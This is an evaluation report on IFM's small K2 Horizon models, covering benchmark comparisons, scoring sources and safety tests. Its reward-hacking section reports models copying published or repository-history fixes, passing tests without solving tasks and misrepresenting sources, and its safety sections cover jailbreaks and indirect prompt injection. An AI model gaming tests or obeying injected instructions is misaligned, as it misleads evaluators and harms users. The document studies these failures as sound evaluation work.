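| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| HLE | 5.4 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 26.3 | 11.9 | 54.9 |
| AIME 2026 | 48.5 | 40.4 | 0.2 | 38.8 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 0.6 | 22.7 |

The 0.9B model is good at mathematics for its size. It scores higher than Qwen3.5 2B, which is about twice as large, on both AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. It also beats MiniCPM5 1B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, by 8.1 points on AIME 2026 but by only 1.3 on AIME 2025 (41.7 against 40.4, according to the model card).

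On GPQA Diamond, the 0.9B model and MiniCPM5 1B both score close to 25, the score expected from guessing, so the one-point difference between them doesn't show which is better at answering science questions. Qwen3.5 2B scores 54.9, so a model with 2 billion parameters can score far above chance.

MBZUAI's launch claim about the 0.9B model's tool use is based on BFCL, where the model scores less than three points above the two rivals of similar size and 15.6 points below Qwen3.5 2B. The HLE scores don't support the claim about its reasoning, since MiniCPM5 1B scores higher.

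HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as an older benchmark, HumanEval, but checks each solution with many more tests, so a program that passes HumanEval+ should also pass HumanEval. Yet IFM's *K2-Horizon-0.9B-Uno* (2026) reports that the 0.9B scored 62.8 on HumanEval and 79.9 on HumanEval+, or 103 problems solved against 131. The page is for the 0.9B's version of the speed-up add-on, but IFM designed the add-on to leave the model's output probabilities unchanged, so it should not have caused the difference. The two runs probably used different prompts or output limits. Under the conditions that produced the lower score, the 0.9B would have fallen behind both MiniCPM5 1B and Qwen3.5 2B on HumanEval+.

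### Qwen3.5 0.8B's near-zero scores

Qwen3.5 0.8B, the rival closest to the 0.9B in nominal size, solved almost none of the competition problems. This may be because IFM tested it without reasoning, which is off by default according to *Qwen3.5 0.8B ONNX*, a copy of the model's documentation.

Scores in three other rows suggest that reasoning was on. IFM's GPQA score of 11.9 is the one Qwen reports for reasoning mode. IFM's BFCL score of 25.3 also matches Qwen's, as reproduced in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 2B*. For HLE, IFM lists 1.1. Artificial Analysis found 1.2 with reasoning on, as republished in Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Reasoning)* (2026). The score with reasoning off was 4.9, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Non-reasoning)* (2026).

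IFM does not state which mode was used for the mathematics tests. Qwen's own table does not show this either, because the 0.8B's scores for two earlier HMMT competitions are blank.

This model seems to do worse with reasoning on. Artificial Analysis measured 11.1 on GPQA Diamond with reasoning and 23.6 without it. When reasoning, the model may often get stuck in a loop or reach its token limit before answering, which could also explain its mathematics scores. A 48-point lead over it is therefore weak evidence of the 0.9B's ability, and MiniCPM5 1B is a much better comparison.

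### Where the rivals' scores come from

The model card for the largest K2 model, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, states that rivals' scores come from Artificial Analysis where available and otherwise from IFM's own tests. IFM may have done the same for the 7B and the 3.7B. The rivals' AA-LCR scores are consistent with this, because they are all multiples of a third of a point, as averages of three runs over 100 questions would be. IFM ran its own models once. It did not follow the same rule for the 0.9B's rivals, because the GPQA score it lists for Qwen3.5 0.8B matches Qwen's figure, not the one from Artificial Analysis.

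Drawing scores from mixed sources does not seem to have disadvantaged the larger Qwen models much on GPQA Diamond. Qwen reports 81.7 for the 9B and 76.2 for the 4B, while IFM lists 80.6 and 77.1.

The harness may matter more in agentic tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the K2 models used a harness called mini-SWE-agent with no step limit, but IFM does not say whether the rivals did too. Scores on this benchmark can change a good deal with a model's tools and prompts. A lead of more than 20 points is unlikely to come from the harness alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

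The K2 models were also trained with Terminus-2, the harness used for Terminal-Bench, which requires every response in a fixed format and rejects any it cannot read. IFM studied the effect of such training in its 375B-A23B model. After reinforcement learning, that model still had 3.26 rejected responses per attempt and solved 46.1% of the tasks. After IFM fine-tuned it on recordings made in Terminus-2, rejections fell to 0.11 per attempt and the success rate rose to 70.2%. Better formatting was only one of several changes. The model also learned to wait for slow programs instead of interrupting them.

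The 3.7B and the 7B followed the same fine-tuning recipe with less data, so they probably had the same kind of training in the harness. A competing model without that training could lose points for formatting even when it could do the task. The training may also help less when the models are used with a different coding tool.

### Strengths and weaknesses

The next table gives each model's lead, in percentage points, over its best rival in IFM's November tables. A minus sign means the rival is ahead.

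| Benchmark | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | – | +24.4 | +21.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | – | +13.9 | +15.4 |
| τ³-Banking | – | +10.9 | +18.2 |
| HMMT February 2026 | +2.5 | +13.6 | +11.3 |
| BFCL v4 | −15.6 | +8.9 | +1.3 |
| AIME 2026 | +8.1 | +5.1 | −0.4 |
| HLE | −1.1 | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| AA-LCR | – | −3.0 | +2.7 |
| SciCode | – | +0.9 | −4.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | +3.9 | −5.2 | −0.5 |
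| GPQA Diamond | −27.6 | −8.2 | −5.0 |

The 3.7B and the 7B are strongest on long tasks with tools and on competition mathematics. Their coding results are more mixed: they are far ahead at repairing software, which IFM trained them on heavily, but Granite 4.2 8B leads both at programming contests. HMMT still separates the best small models, but AIME 2026 no longer does, since the 3.7B, the 7B and Granite score within a point of one another on it.

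All three K2 models trail on GPQA Diamond, which depends heavily on knowledge of science. Before post-training, each also scored below its Qwen counterpart on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The 3.7B and the 7B do lead on HLE, but about two fifths of that test is mathematics, so a model can do well on it without knowing many facts.

The clearest test of stored knowledge is AA-Omniscience, in which models answer factual questions without looking anything up. IFM reports 7.2% correct answers for the 0.9B and 14.3% for the 7B, compared with 23.0% for the 375B-A23B. Google's DiffusionGemma, with 26 billion parameters, scored higher than the 7B at 17.7%, although it solved only 18.7% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

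The 3.7B's scores follow the same pattern against the larger models compared with the 7B. It scores higher than Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and Granite 4.2 8B on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and HMMT, but below Qwen and Gemma on GPQA Diamond. Training on worked solutions and agentic tasks can apparently make up for a small network in some kinds of work, but storing facts requires parameters.

AA-Omniscience separately measures how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it does not know a fact, which matters for a personal assistant. The 32B model scored 69.7 and the 375B-A23B model scored 74.7. IFM does not report this figure for any of the three small models.

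## Reward hacking and safety tests

The answers to SWE-bench Verified, where the 7B model has its largest lead, are public. Each task is a bug that an open-source project's developers have already fixed, and a model passes if its fix satisfies the project's tests. A model with internet access can sometimes find the developers' fix and copy it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the work it is meant to measure.

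The 7B reportedly scored about 82 on SWE-bench Verified by finding published answers, and IFM said this score did not reflect real engineering skill. IFM published lower scores of 70.6 in September and 72.4 in November. If the settings were otherwise the same, the gap between 82 and 70.6 means that the model fixed about 57 more of the 500 bugs when it had access to the answers. Neither IFM's September card for the 7B nor the evaluation chapter of *K2-Horizon* mentions the score of 82 or explains how IFM noticed the problem.

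The chapter describes how IFM protected the November scores by cutting off the internet while the model was working and restoring it only to check the result. IFM did the same for the 3.7B, which scored 65.6. IFM does not report in the chapter whether the 3.7B also looked up answers when it had the chance, or whether anyone reviewed the recorded attempts of either model.

Other evaluators have seen similar drops in performance after blocking access to the answers. The US standards agency NIST cites a case in which the company Scale AI caught models searching for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

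### Answers in a project's history

Blocking the internet may not be enough, because a copy of a project's code can include its history, and the history can contain the later fix. Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, cut off access to both the internet and the project history on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark with longer tasks. The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

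Before the change, Opus retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55 of its 87 points. It lost only 14 points without access, so it could solve most of those bugs itself. Looking up an answer is therefore poor evidence that a model could not have worked it out. The two models lost different amounts, so open access distorts comparisons between models as well as individual scores.

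In describing its SWE-bench Verified runs, IFM mentions only the internet and does not state whether the projects' histories still contained the fixes. Some of the 7B model's score of 72.4 could still come from fixes it found there.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during reinforcement learning, in environments that leaked the answers. The 3.7B and the 7B could have learned it from their own reinforcement learning on code or from the larger models' demonstrations, but IFM's evaluation does not examine whether they did.

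### The audit of the 375B-A23B

IFM ran one reward-hacking audit, on the 375B-A23B. The model attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 eight times and passed 500 of the 712 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each passing attempt alongside the task, the reference solution and the checker's output. It flagged 24 passes, on 10 different tasks. In 22 of them the model had used answers it found in the task's files or online, and in the other two it had made the tests pass without solving the task. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

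IFM followed a method from Artificial Analysis. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces judging instructions that include the company's additions. They tell the judge to consider what the model obtained, not which websites it visited. The model may read documentation but not download the solution, and a failed search for the solution does not by itself count against it. This kind of audit estimates how much reward hacking inflated a score, but does not measure how often the model tried it, which was Gui's question.

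Terminal-Bench's maintainers score reward-hacked attempts as zero on their 2.0 leaderboard. Under that rule the 375B-A23B would score 66.9, but IFM's main results table still lists 70.2. IFM does not report any human check of the judge's verdicts.

The audit does not cover the 0.9B, 3.7B or 7B models, and IFM does not mention blocking internet access when it ran the 3.7B and 7B on Terminal-Bench. The 375B-A23B's rate of 4.8% may not apply to the small models. A small model could be worse at finding answers, but it could also be more likely to look for them. Their training also differed, since the 375B-A23B had no coding expert.

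Even so, reward hacking is unlikely to explain the 7B's whole lead on Terminal-Bench. The model passed about 119 of 267 attempts, roughly 41 more than Qwen3.5 9B would have passed at its reported rate. Even if all of Qwen's passes were legitimate, more than a third of the 7B's would have to come from reward hacking to erase the lead.

### Weak tests and the 7B's lead

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) audited several agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, and found undeserved passes that were not clear cases of reward hacking. In one, an agent put its tests in the wrong file. In another, an agent claimed that an article supported its answer, although the text it had retrieved did not.

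The main problem of this kind in SWE-bench Verified is tests that accept wrong fixes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 of the tasks and found that 28.5% had tests weak enough for an incorrect fix to pass. Across 134 sets of results from frontier models, scores were about 14 points higher on the weakly tested tasks than on well-tested ones of the same rated difficulty. Some of the difference may arise because the weakly tested bugs are easier in ways not reflected in the ratings.

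If the whole difference came from wrong fixes, and the sample is representative, weak tests would add

$$0.285 \times 14.1 \approx 4.0$$

points to a typical model's overall score, or about 20 bugs out of 500. The 7B leads Qwen3.5 9B by 108 bugs, and Qwen would have benefited from the weak tests as well. They therefore explain little of the gap, although they are a good reason not to read 72.4 as the share of bugs that the 7B really fixed.

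Bad tasks can also make scores too low. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject correct fixes because they require details missing from the task description, while others accept incomplete fixes. The estimate does not apply to SWE-bench Verified, but it means that switching to the newer benchmark would not settle whether the scores are accurate. IFM reports no SWE-bench Pro scores for the small models.

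IFM does not say whether the rival models had internet access. If they did, they may have looked up some answers, in which case the 7B's true lead would be larger than the published one. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the benchmark's bugs come from public projects and blocking the internet does not stop a model from recalling a fix it saw during training.

The 7B is probably well ahead of its rivals at repairing bugs of the kind in SWE-bench Verified, but there is much weaker evidence that it would lead by 20 points on a company's private code. A fairer test would run all four models with the same harness on recent bugs, with the internet blocked and the later fixes removed from each repository's history.

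### Safety in chat

IFM tested all six models for safety, including the three small ones. In the chat tests, each model answered 16,458 items from 88 sets of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. Some items are open requests for harmful help, and others are jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past the model's training. The tests also check for bias and false statements, and they include harmless questions that sound dangerous, to catch models that refuse too much. Scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

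On openly harmful requests, the average score falls from 0.976 for the 375B-A23B to 0.873 for the 0.9B. The 0.9B still refuses most of them, but it falls short of a perfect score by about five times as much as the 375B-A23B. IFM describes the decline as gradual and gives the scores for the 3.7B and 7B only on a chart. It found that models down to the 7B resist jailbreaks about as well as the largest model.

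The 3.7B and 0.9B models fall further behind the 7B on tasks that need judgement than on plain refusals. They are worse at recognising physical dangers, getting facts right and resisting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. These weaknesses matter for a phone assistant because a user with no harmful intent can still get a dangerous answer.

IFM found four other weaknesses at every size, and blames the training recipe for them. It illustrates them with scores for the 375B-A23B:

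| Weakness | Test | Score, 375B-A23B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | OR-Bench Hard-1k | 0.475 |
| | FalseReject | 0.505 |
| Letting users override or extract the developer's instructions | Prompt Injection | 0.705 |
| | Gandalf | 0.735 |
| Giving in to role-play and other jailbreaks | JBDistill-Bench | 0.705 |
| | Persona modulation | 0.740 |
| Helping with cyberattacks | Cyberattack Assistance | 0.760 |

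IFM put the same questions to K2-V2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but did not test any small models from other developers, so the results cannot show how the 7B's safety compares with that of Qwen3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B. IFM also tested knowledge and neutrality on subjects specific to the United Arab Emirates, but among the K2 Horizon models, it reports those results only for the 375B-A23B.

All the prompts were fixed in advance. A real attacker can change approach after each refusal, so IFM expects its scores to be optimistic.

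### Safety with tools

A model with tools can carry out harmful actions as well as describe them, so IFM tested the models on 254 malicious tasks and 57 ordinary ones. The models could use a browser, write and run code, and work with files in isolated test environments. Each model had one attempt per task.

For most of the malicious tasks, GPT-4o rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (substantial or complete). IFM's main measure is the share of attempts rated below 2, in which the model gave no practically useful help. Over all malicious tasks, the 375B-A23B scored 58.3%, about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58.7%) but below Kimi K3 (65.4%) and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (71.6%).

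For the small models, IFM reports this measure only on direct requests, where the user openly asks for something harmful. The table shows a range or a maximum when that is all IFM gives.

| Type of direct request | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B | 375B-A23B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing malicious code | 37.5% | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Harmful use of tools | 60.0% | 80–85% | 80–85% | 80–85% |
| Harmful tasks on websites (SafeArena) | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
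| Malicious work with files | At most 50% | At most 50% | At most 50% | 50.0% |
| Running malicious code | 0.0% | At most 30.8% | At most 30.8% | 23.1% |

The 3.7B and 7B models do well when the wording of a request reveals the harm, but badly when the harm lies in an action. A request to write malicious software usually contains words that a model has learned to refuse, but a command that deletes or copies files can look like ordinary work, and the correct response depends on whether the user has the right to do it. IFM calls this weakness "shallow safety" and found it at every size.

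The groups of tasks are small, so differences between individual models are less reliable than the general pattern. The suite has only 21 direct coding requests, and the percentages for writing malicious code are consistent with a group of eight tasks, in which case the 0.9B model's 37.5% would be three tasks.

The 0.9B's 90% on websites probably reflects inability rather than caution. IFM suggests that the model often failed to operate the website at all, which counts as giving no harmful help. Readers could better tell the two apart if they knew how often the small models completed the 57 ordinary tasks. IFM gives that figure for the 375B-A23B (86.0%) and the 32B (66.7%) but not for the small models.

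The most important missing result is how well the small models resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or tool result that the model reads while working for someone else. The 375B-A23B fully refused the hidden instructions in only 2.5% of these tasks and gave the attacker useful help in 62.5%. IFM ran the small models on the same tasks but does not report their results separately. A local assistant that reads email or a coding tool that reads other people's files would face this kind of attack.

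### IFM's advice

IFM considers the three larger models viable for chat, provided that developers test them for the intended use and add external safeguards. For the 3.7B and the 0.9B, it also advises limiting them to tasks that don't involve physical safety, factual questions or other areas where their judgement is weak. This is a serious restriction for the 0.9B, since people routinely ask a general phone assistant factual questions. IFM places the 7B in neither group, although it scored closer to the larger models on jailbreak tests.

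IFM's advice on tool use is stricter and covers the whole family. It recommends human approval for consequential actions and tight limits on file access and code execution. It concludes that its tests do not support letting any of the six models use tools unsupervised or with broad permissions. The tests did not cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or the models' ability to deceive and persuade.

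This advice limits the agentic work that IFM promotes the 3.7B and 7B for. The September card for the 7B has no safety results or warnings, and its page includes commands for connecting the model to agent programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Someone who set up the model using only that page would not learn about the limits IFM recommended two months later.

### Running a model without a provider

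A K2 Horizon model on a user's own phone or laptop works without contacting IFM, so IFM cannot do what the provider of an online model can: filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close abusive accounts and replace a faulty model for everyone at once. It also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If IFM publishes a safer version, as it did with the versions repaired against repetitive loops, each user or app developer has to install it.

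The safeguards IFM recommends therefore depend on whoever sets up the model. An app developer can add a filter, ask for confirmation before the model deletes a file, and keep it out of folders it does not need. But a user who runs the weights directly can leave all of this out. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests, so the refusal scores apply only to the model as IFM released it.

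Running the model locally is also safer because private documents and conversations can stay on the device. This protection weakens if the model has internet tools, since a hidden instruction in a web page could cause it to send a private file elsewhere.

The small models probably add little to what a determined attacker can already do, because much more capable models, such as Kimi K3, are available as open weights. For most phone and laptop owners, the more likely dangers are wrong advice that sounds confident and an agent that follows a stranger's instructions.

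## Comparison with other small open models of 2026

The main alternatives to the small K2 Horizon models are Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4, IBM's Granite 4.2 and OpenBMB's MiniCPM5. IFM compared its models with most of these, but not with MiniCPM5 2B, which appeared at about the same time as K2 Horizon. MiniCPM5 2B has half as many stored parameters as K2 Horizon 3.7B but scores higher on six of the 11 benchmarks in IFM's table for the 3.7B.

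IFM did include the smaller MiniCPM5 1B in its comparisons. IFM's September card for the 0.9B calls the model "OpenBMB-1B", after its developer, and the November report lists the same scores under its correct name. Tsinghua University's language-processing laboratory and the company ModelBest founded OpenBMB in 2022.

### Size and features

| Model | Stored parameters (billions) | Image or audio input | Languages | Context window (1K = 1,024 tokens) | Licence | Release |
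|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | About 0.8 | Image | 201 | 256K | Apache 2.0 | 2 March 2026 |
| **K2 Horizon 0.9B** | 1.08 | None | English | 128K | Apache 2.0 | 3 September 2026 |
| MiniCPM5 1B | 1.08 | None | – | 128K | Apache 2.0 | May 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Over 2 | Image | 201 | 256K | Apache 2.0 | 2 March 2026 |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 2.52 | None | – | 128K | Apache 2.0 | September 2026 |
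| Granite 4.2 3B | About 4 | None | 12 | 128K | Apache 2.0 | 25 August 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | About 4.6 | Image | 201 | 256K | Apache 2.0 | 2 March 2026 |
| **K2 Horizon 3.7B** | 5.06 | None | English | 512K | Apache 2.0 | 3 September 2026 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 | Image, audio | Over 140 | 128K | Apache 2.0 | April 2026 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | Image, audio | Over 140 | 128K | Apache 2.0 | April 2026 |
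| **K2 Horizon 7B** | 9.00 | None | English | 512K | Apache 2.0 | 3 September 2026 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | About 9 | None | 12 | 128K | Apache 2.0 | 25 August 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9–10 | Image | 201 | 256K | Apache 2.0 | 2 March 2026 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 11.95 | Image, audio | Over 140 | 256K | Apache 2.0 | 2026 |

The models' names don't reliably indicate how many parameters they store. Google's E2B and E4B are named for their "effective" parameters, which exclude large lookup tables, so the E2B stores slightly more parameters than the K2 3.7B. DataNorth's *IBM releases Granite 4.2* reports that Hugging Face lists IBM's 3B and 8B models as 4B and 9B. Qwen3.5 4B is smaller than the K2 3.7B, partly because it uses a single table for input and output.

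The K2 Horizon models can't read photos, screenshots or scanned pages, which limits their use as phone assistants. Every Qwen3.5 model can. On MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports 69.2% for the 9B, 65.4% for the 4B and 25.8% for the 0.8B. Gemma 4 12B also takes audio and video frames, as Towards AI's *TAI #208* describes.

In its model cards, IFM makes no claims about languages other than English, although the training data for the 3.7B and 7B models covered 17 languages. IBM tested Granite 4.2 8B in 12 languages, including Arabic, according to the model summary republished by FriendliAI. *Qwen3.5 Small Models Unveiled*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, puts the number of languages Qwen3.5 supports at 201. These counts don't show how well a model writes in each language, but they give someone who needs Korean or Czech a reason to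 try Granite or Qwen first.

The 3.7B and 7B have the longest standard context windows in the table, though IBM says Granite can also be extended to 512K. On RULER, the long-context benchmark that IFM used during mid-training, IBM reports that Granite 4.2 8B scored 81.0 at 64K and 71.4 at 128K. The K2 7B scored 82.7 and 76.9. IFM and IBM ran their tests separately, so the small difference at 64K means little, but the 7B seems to perform somewhat better at 128K.

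MiniCPM5 has the practical advantage of a conventional design. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 1B* describes a standard Llama network, which existing programs can load without special code. In September, IFM still had to direct K2 Horizon users to its own modified copy of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers.

### Independent tests of K2 Horizon

The best independent evidence concerns the 3.7B. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* lists it and MiniCPM5 2B as the two highest scorers on the company's Progress Index v1 among open models with up to 4 billion parameters. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B and Alibaba's older Qwen3 4B 2507 come next. This is good evidence for IFM's claim that the 3.7B is among the best very small models.

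However, the 3.7B belongs in that class only by its backbone count. Qwen3.5 4B stores fewer parameters than the 3.7B but appears to be too large for the class. In its 7 September review of MiniCPM5 2B, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Granite 4.2 3B the runner-up among models under 4 billion parameters, with 11 points on its Intelligence Index, although it gave Qwen3.5 4B an estimated 14 points. It also wrote that MiniCPM5 2B had 44% fewer parameters than Qwen3.5 4B, which puts the Qwen model at about 4.6 billion. Artificial Analysis therefore seems to have used the full count for Qwen and the backbone count for K2.

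This removes a serious competitor, Qwen3.5 4B. In March, it scored 27 on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, 9 points more than Qwen3 4B 2507, which is now fourth on the Progress Index. The 3.7B might still score higher than Qwen3.5 4B. But if Artificial Analysis counted all the parameters, the 3.7B would move into the next size class, 4 to 40 billion parameters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, the leaders in that class are Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B, both more than five times as large as the 3.7B.

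One documented user test was less favourable. MindStudio ran three K2 Horizon models that fit on a single graphics processor and concluded that they were not yet worth using for coding or multilingual production work. All three struggled to write a program from scratch, and tool calling through vLLM did not work for any of them. They handled major world languages well but failed badly in languages with little training data. One of the three was the 32B, so at most two were small models, and the tool-calling problem could have come from new software rather than the models. The test is still a useful warning because IFM promotes the models for tool use.

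There appear to be no independent benchmark results for the 0.9B or the 7B, either from Artificial Analysis or in academic papers.

### Where IFM's figures for rivals differ from others

OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B* marks which of its scores Artificial Analysis measured. For both Qwen3.5 4B and Granite 4.2 3B, six of those scores match IFM's exactly: τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1, SciCode, HLE, GPQA Diamond and AA-LCR. This helps to confirm that IFM used Artificial Analysis's figures for its rivals and did not lower their scores on these benchmarks by testing them badly.

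Other benchmarks show larger differences. The last column gives the score of the K2 model that IFM compared with each rival.

| Rival and benchmark | IFM's figure | Other figure | K2 Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 8B, SciCode | 30.4 | 36.1 (IBM) | 33.6 (7B) |
| Granite 4.2 8B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 18.4 | 20.6 (IBM) | 44.6 (7B) |
| Granite 4.2 8B, BFCL v4 | 48.4 | 50.3 or 52.4 (IBM) | 67.0 (7B) |
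| Granite 4.2 3B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.7 | 58.9 (OpenBMB) | 64.5 (3.7B) |
| Granite 4.2 3B, SWE-bench Verified | 32.2 | 36.8 (OpenBMB) | 65.6 (3.7B) |
| Qwen3.5 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 41.2 | 33.6 (OpenBMB) | 65.6 (3.7B) |
| Qwen3.5 2B, AIME 2026 | 38.8 | 29.0 (OpenBMB) | 48.5 (0.9B) |
| Qwen3.5 2B, GPQA Diamond | 54.9 | 45.6 (Artificial Analysis) | 27.3 (0.9B) |

Only two of these differences would change the ranking. With IBM's own SciCode score, Granite 4.2 8B would rank above the K2 7B. But IBM used a different evaluation framework, and Artificial Analysis measured 31% for Granite, close to the figure IFM lists. IFM's comparison is fairer because the K2 7B's score comes from the Artificial Analysis setup.

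IFM's choice of source for Granite 4.2 3B's LiveCodeBench score made its own model look worse by comparison. IFM's figure matches the 69.7 that IBM reports, as reproduced in Replicate's *granite 4.2 8b*. OpenBMB measured only 58.9, which would put the K2 3.7B ahead. OpenBMB may have used a shorter output limit or a different prompt.

Even IBM's figures for Granite 4.2 8B vary, with a BFCL score of 52.4 on Replicate and 50.3 on IBM's website. Differences of two or three points between models from different developers are therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

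IFM gives Granite 4.2 8B a SWE-bench Verified score of 47.7. IBM reports the same score, so IFM probably copied it instead of running Granite in the same harness as the 7B K2 model. For the smaller models, IFM's and OpenBMB's scores differ by 5 to 8 points, in opposite directions for Granite and Qwen. These differences suggest roughly how much the test setup can affect scores, and they are far smaller than the K2 models' leads of more than 20 points.

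### Around 1 billion stored parameters

The K2 0.9B and MiniCPM5 1B each have about 1.08 billion parameters. MiniCPM5 1B uses 0.40 billion of them for its token tables, twice as many as the 0.9B, which leaves 0.68 billion for its backbone, compared with 0.88 billion in the 0.9B. The K2 model's smaller vocabulary therefore makes room for a backbone about 30% larger in the same memory.

In IFM's tests, the 0.9B model led on seven of eight benchmarks, most clearly in competition mathematics. Its 14.7-point lead over MiniCPM5 1B on HumanEval+ is doubtful. IFM lists a score of 65.2 for MiniCPM5 1B, but that model's developers have reported 78.7, which would cut the lead to two problems out of 164. MiniCPM5 1B can answer with or without written reasoning, and the two scores might differ because they were measured in different modes.

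MiniCPM5 1B has the better independent record. In May, Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gave it 17.9 points on the Intelligence Index, compared with 16.3 for Qwen3.5 2B and 10.5 for Qwen3.5 0.8B. It ran without reasoning and used about one thirty-first as many output tokens as Qwen3.5 2B, which is an advantage on a phone.

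MiniCPM5 1B also left most of the factual questions unanswered in AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers. It scored −1, while Qwen3.5 0.8B, without reasoning, scored −89. The higher score doesn't show broad knowledge, but a model this small is bound to have large gaps, and leaving a question unanswered is safer than giving a wrong answer.

The two models finished training in a similar way, with specialised teachers and on-policy distillation. OpenBMB reports that its reinforcement learning and distillation together raised average scores on mathematics, code and instruction following by about 16 points and cut the share of responses that hit the length limit by about 29 percentage points.

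On current evidence, the 0.9B is the best model of its size for hard mathematics. MiniCPM5 1B looks better for a general assistant that has to answer quickly and avoid making things up. Their BFCL scores are too close to show which is better at tool use. Someone who can run the larger Qwen3.5 2B would get much better performance on tool use and science, as well as image input.

### From 2.5 to 5 billion stored parameters

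The table sets IFM's scores for the K2 3.7B beside those on OpenBMB's card, which combines OpenBMB's own tests with results from Artificial Analysis.

| Benchmark | K2 3.7B | MiniCPM5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 17.7 | **20.8** | 6.8 |
| BFCL v4 | 64.6 | **66.6** | 56.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | **65.6** | 46.4 | 33.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | **39.7** | 8.6 | 25.8 |
| SciCode | 25.8 | **26.3** | 16.1 |
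| LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.5 | **69.1** | 56.4 |
| HLE | **14.0** | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.9 | 70.2 | **77.1** |
| AA-LCR | 58.0 | 59.0 | **61.0** |
| AIME 2026 | **90.8** | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| HMMT February 2026 | **75.2** | 63.8 | 64.0 |

With MiniCPM5 2B included, the 3.7B comes first on five of the 11 benchmarks instead of eight. MiniCPM5 2B beats it on the other six, but by at most 4.6 points, while the 3.7B leads by up to 31 points. The ranking therefore depends on whether one counts wins or averages scores. The 3.7B has the higher simple average, at 53.2 against 47.8, but much of that lead comes from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

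Those two benchmarks are also the ones that IFM's training most resembled. A lead on SWE-bench Verified in particular may not carry over to other sets of software bugs. eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* reports that MiniCPM5 2B beats Qwen3.5 4B on it by 46.4 to 33.6 but loses on the related SWE-bench Pro by 14.4 to 28.2. The 3.7B has no SWE-bench Pro score, so a similar reversal can't be ruled out.

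Artificial Analysis gave MiniCPM5 2B 15 points in September, one more than its estimate for Qwen3.5 4B. On its test of realistic office tasks, where human work scores 1,000, MiniCPM5 2B scored 831, Granite 4.2 8B 647 and Gemma 4 E4B 178. MiniCPM5 2B attempted 29% of the AA-Omniscience questions and answered 8% of the full set correctly. It gave no answer to 78% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about 20% for Qwen3.5 4B in March.

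The small Gemma models do poorly on OpenBMB's card. The E2B solved 2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and the E4B 15%, and both scored below 50% on AIME 2026. Some of these figures may be too low, because OpenBMB's settings may not have suited Gemma. It lists 31.4 and 44.4 for the two models on IFEval, a fairly easy test of following instructions, while most of the other models score above 85. But Artificial Analysis also found them well below the K2 3.7B, with 43.3 and 57.6 on GPQA Diamond. The main reason to choose the small Gemma models is that they accept images and speech.

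Granite 4.2 3B is stronger at following instructions. IBM reports 74.3 on IFBench, and OpenBMB measured 73.0, compared with 66.3 for MiniCPM5 2B and 59.0 for Qwen3.5 4B. *K2-Horizon* describes how IFM ran IFBench on the 3.7B and 7B models, but its comparison tables for them have no IFBench row.

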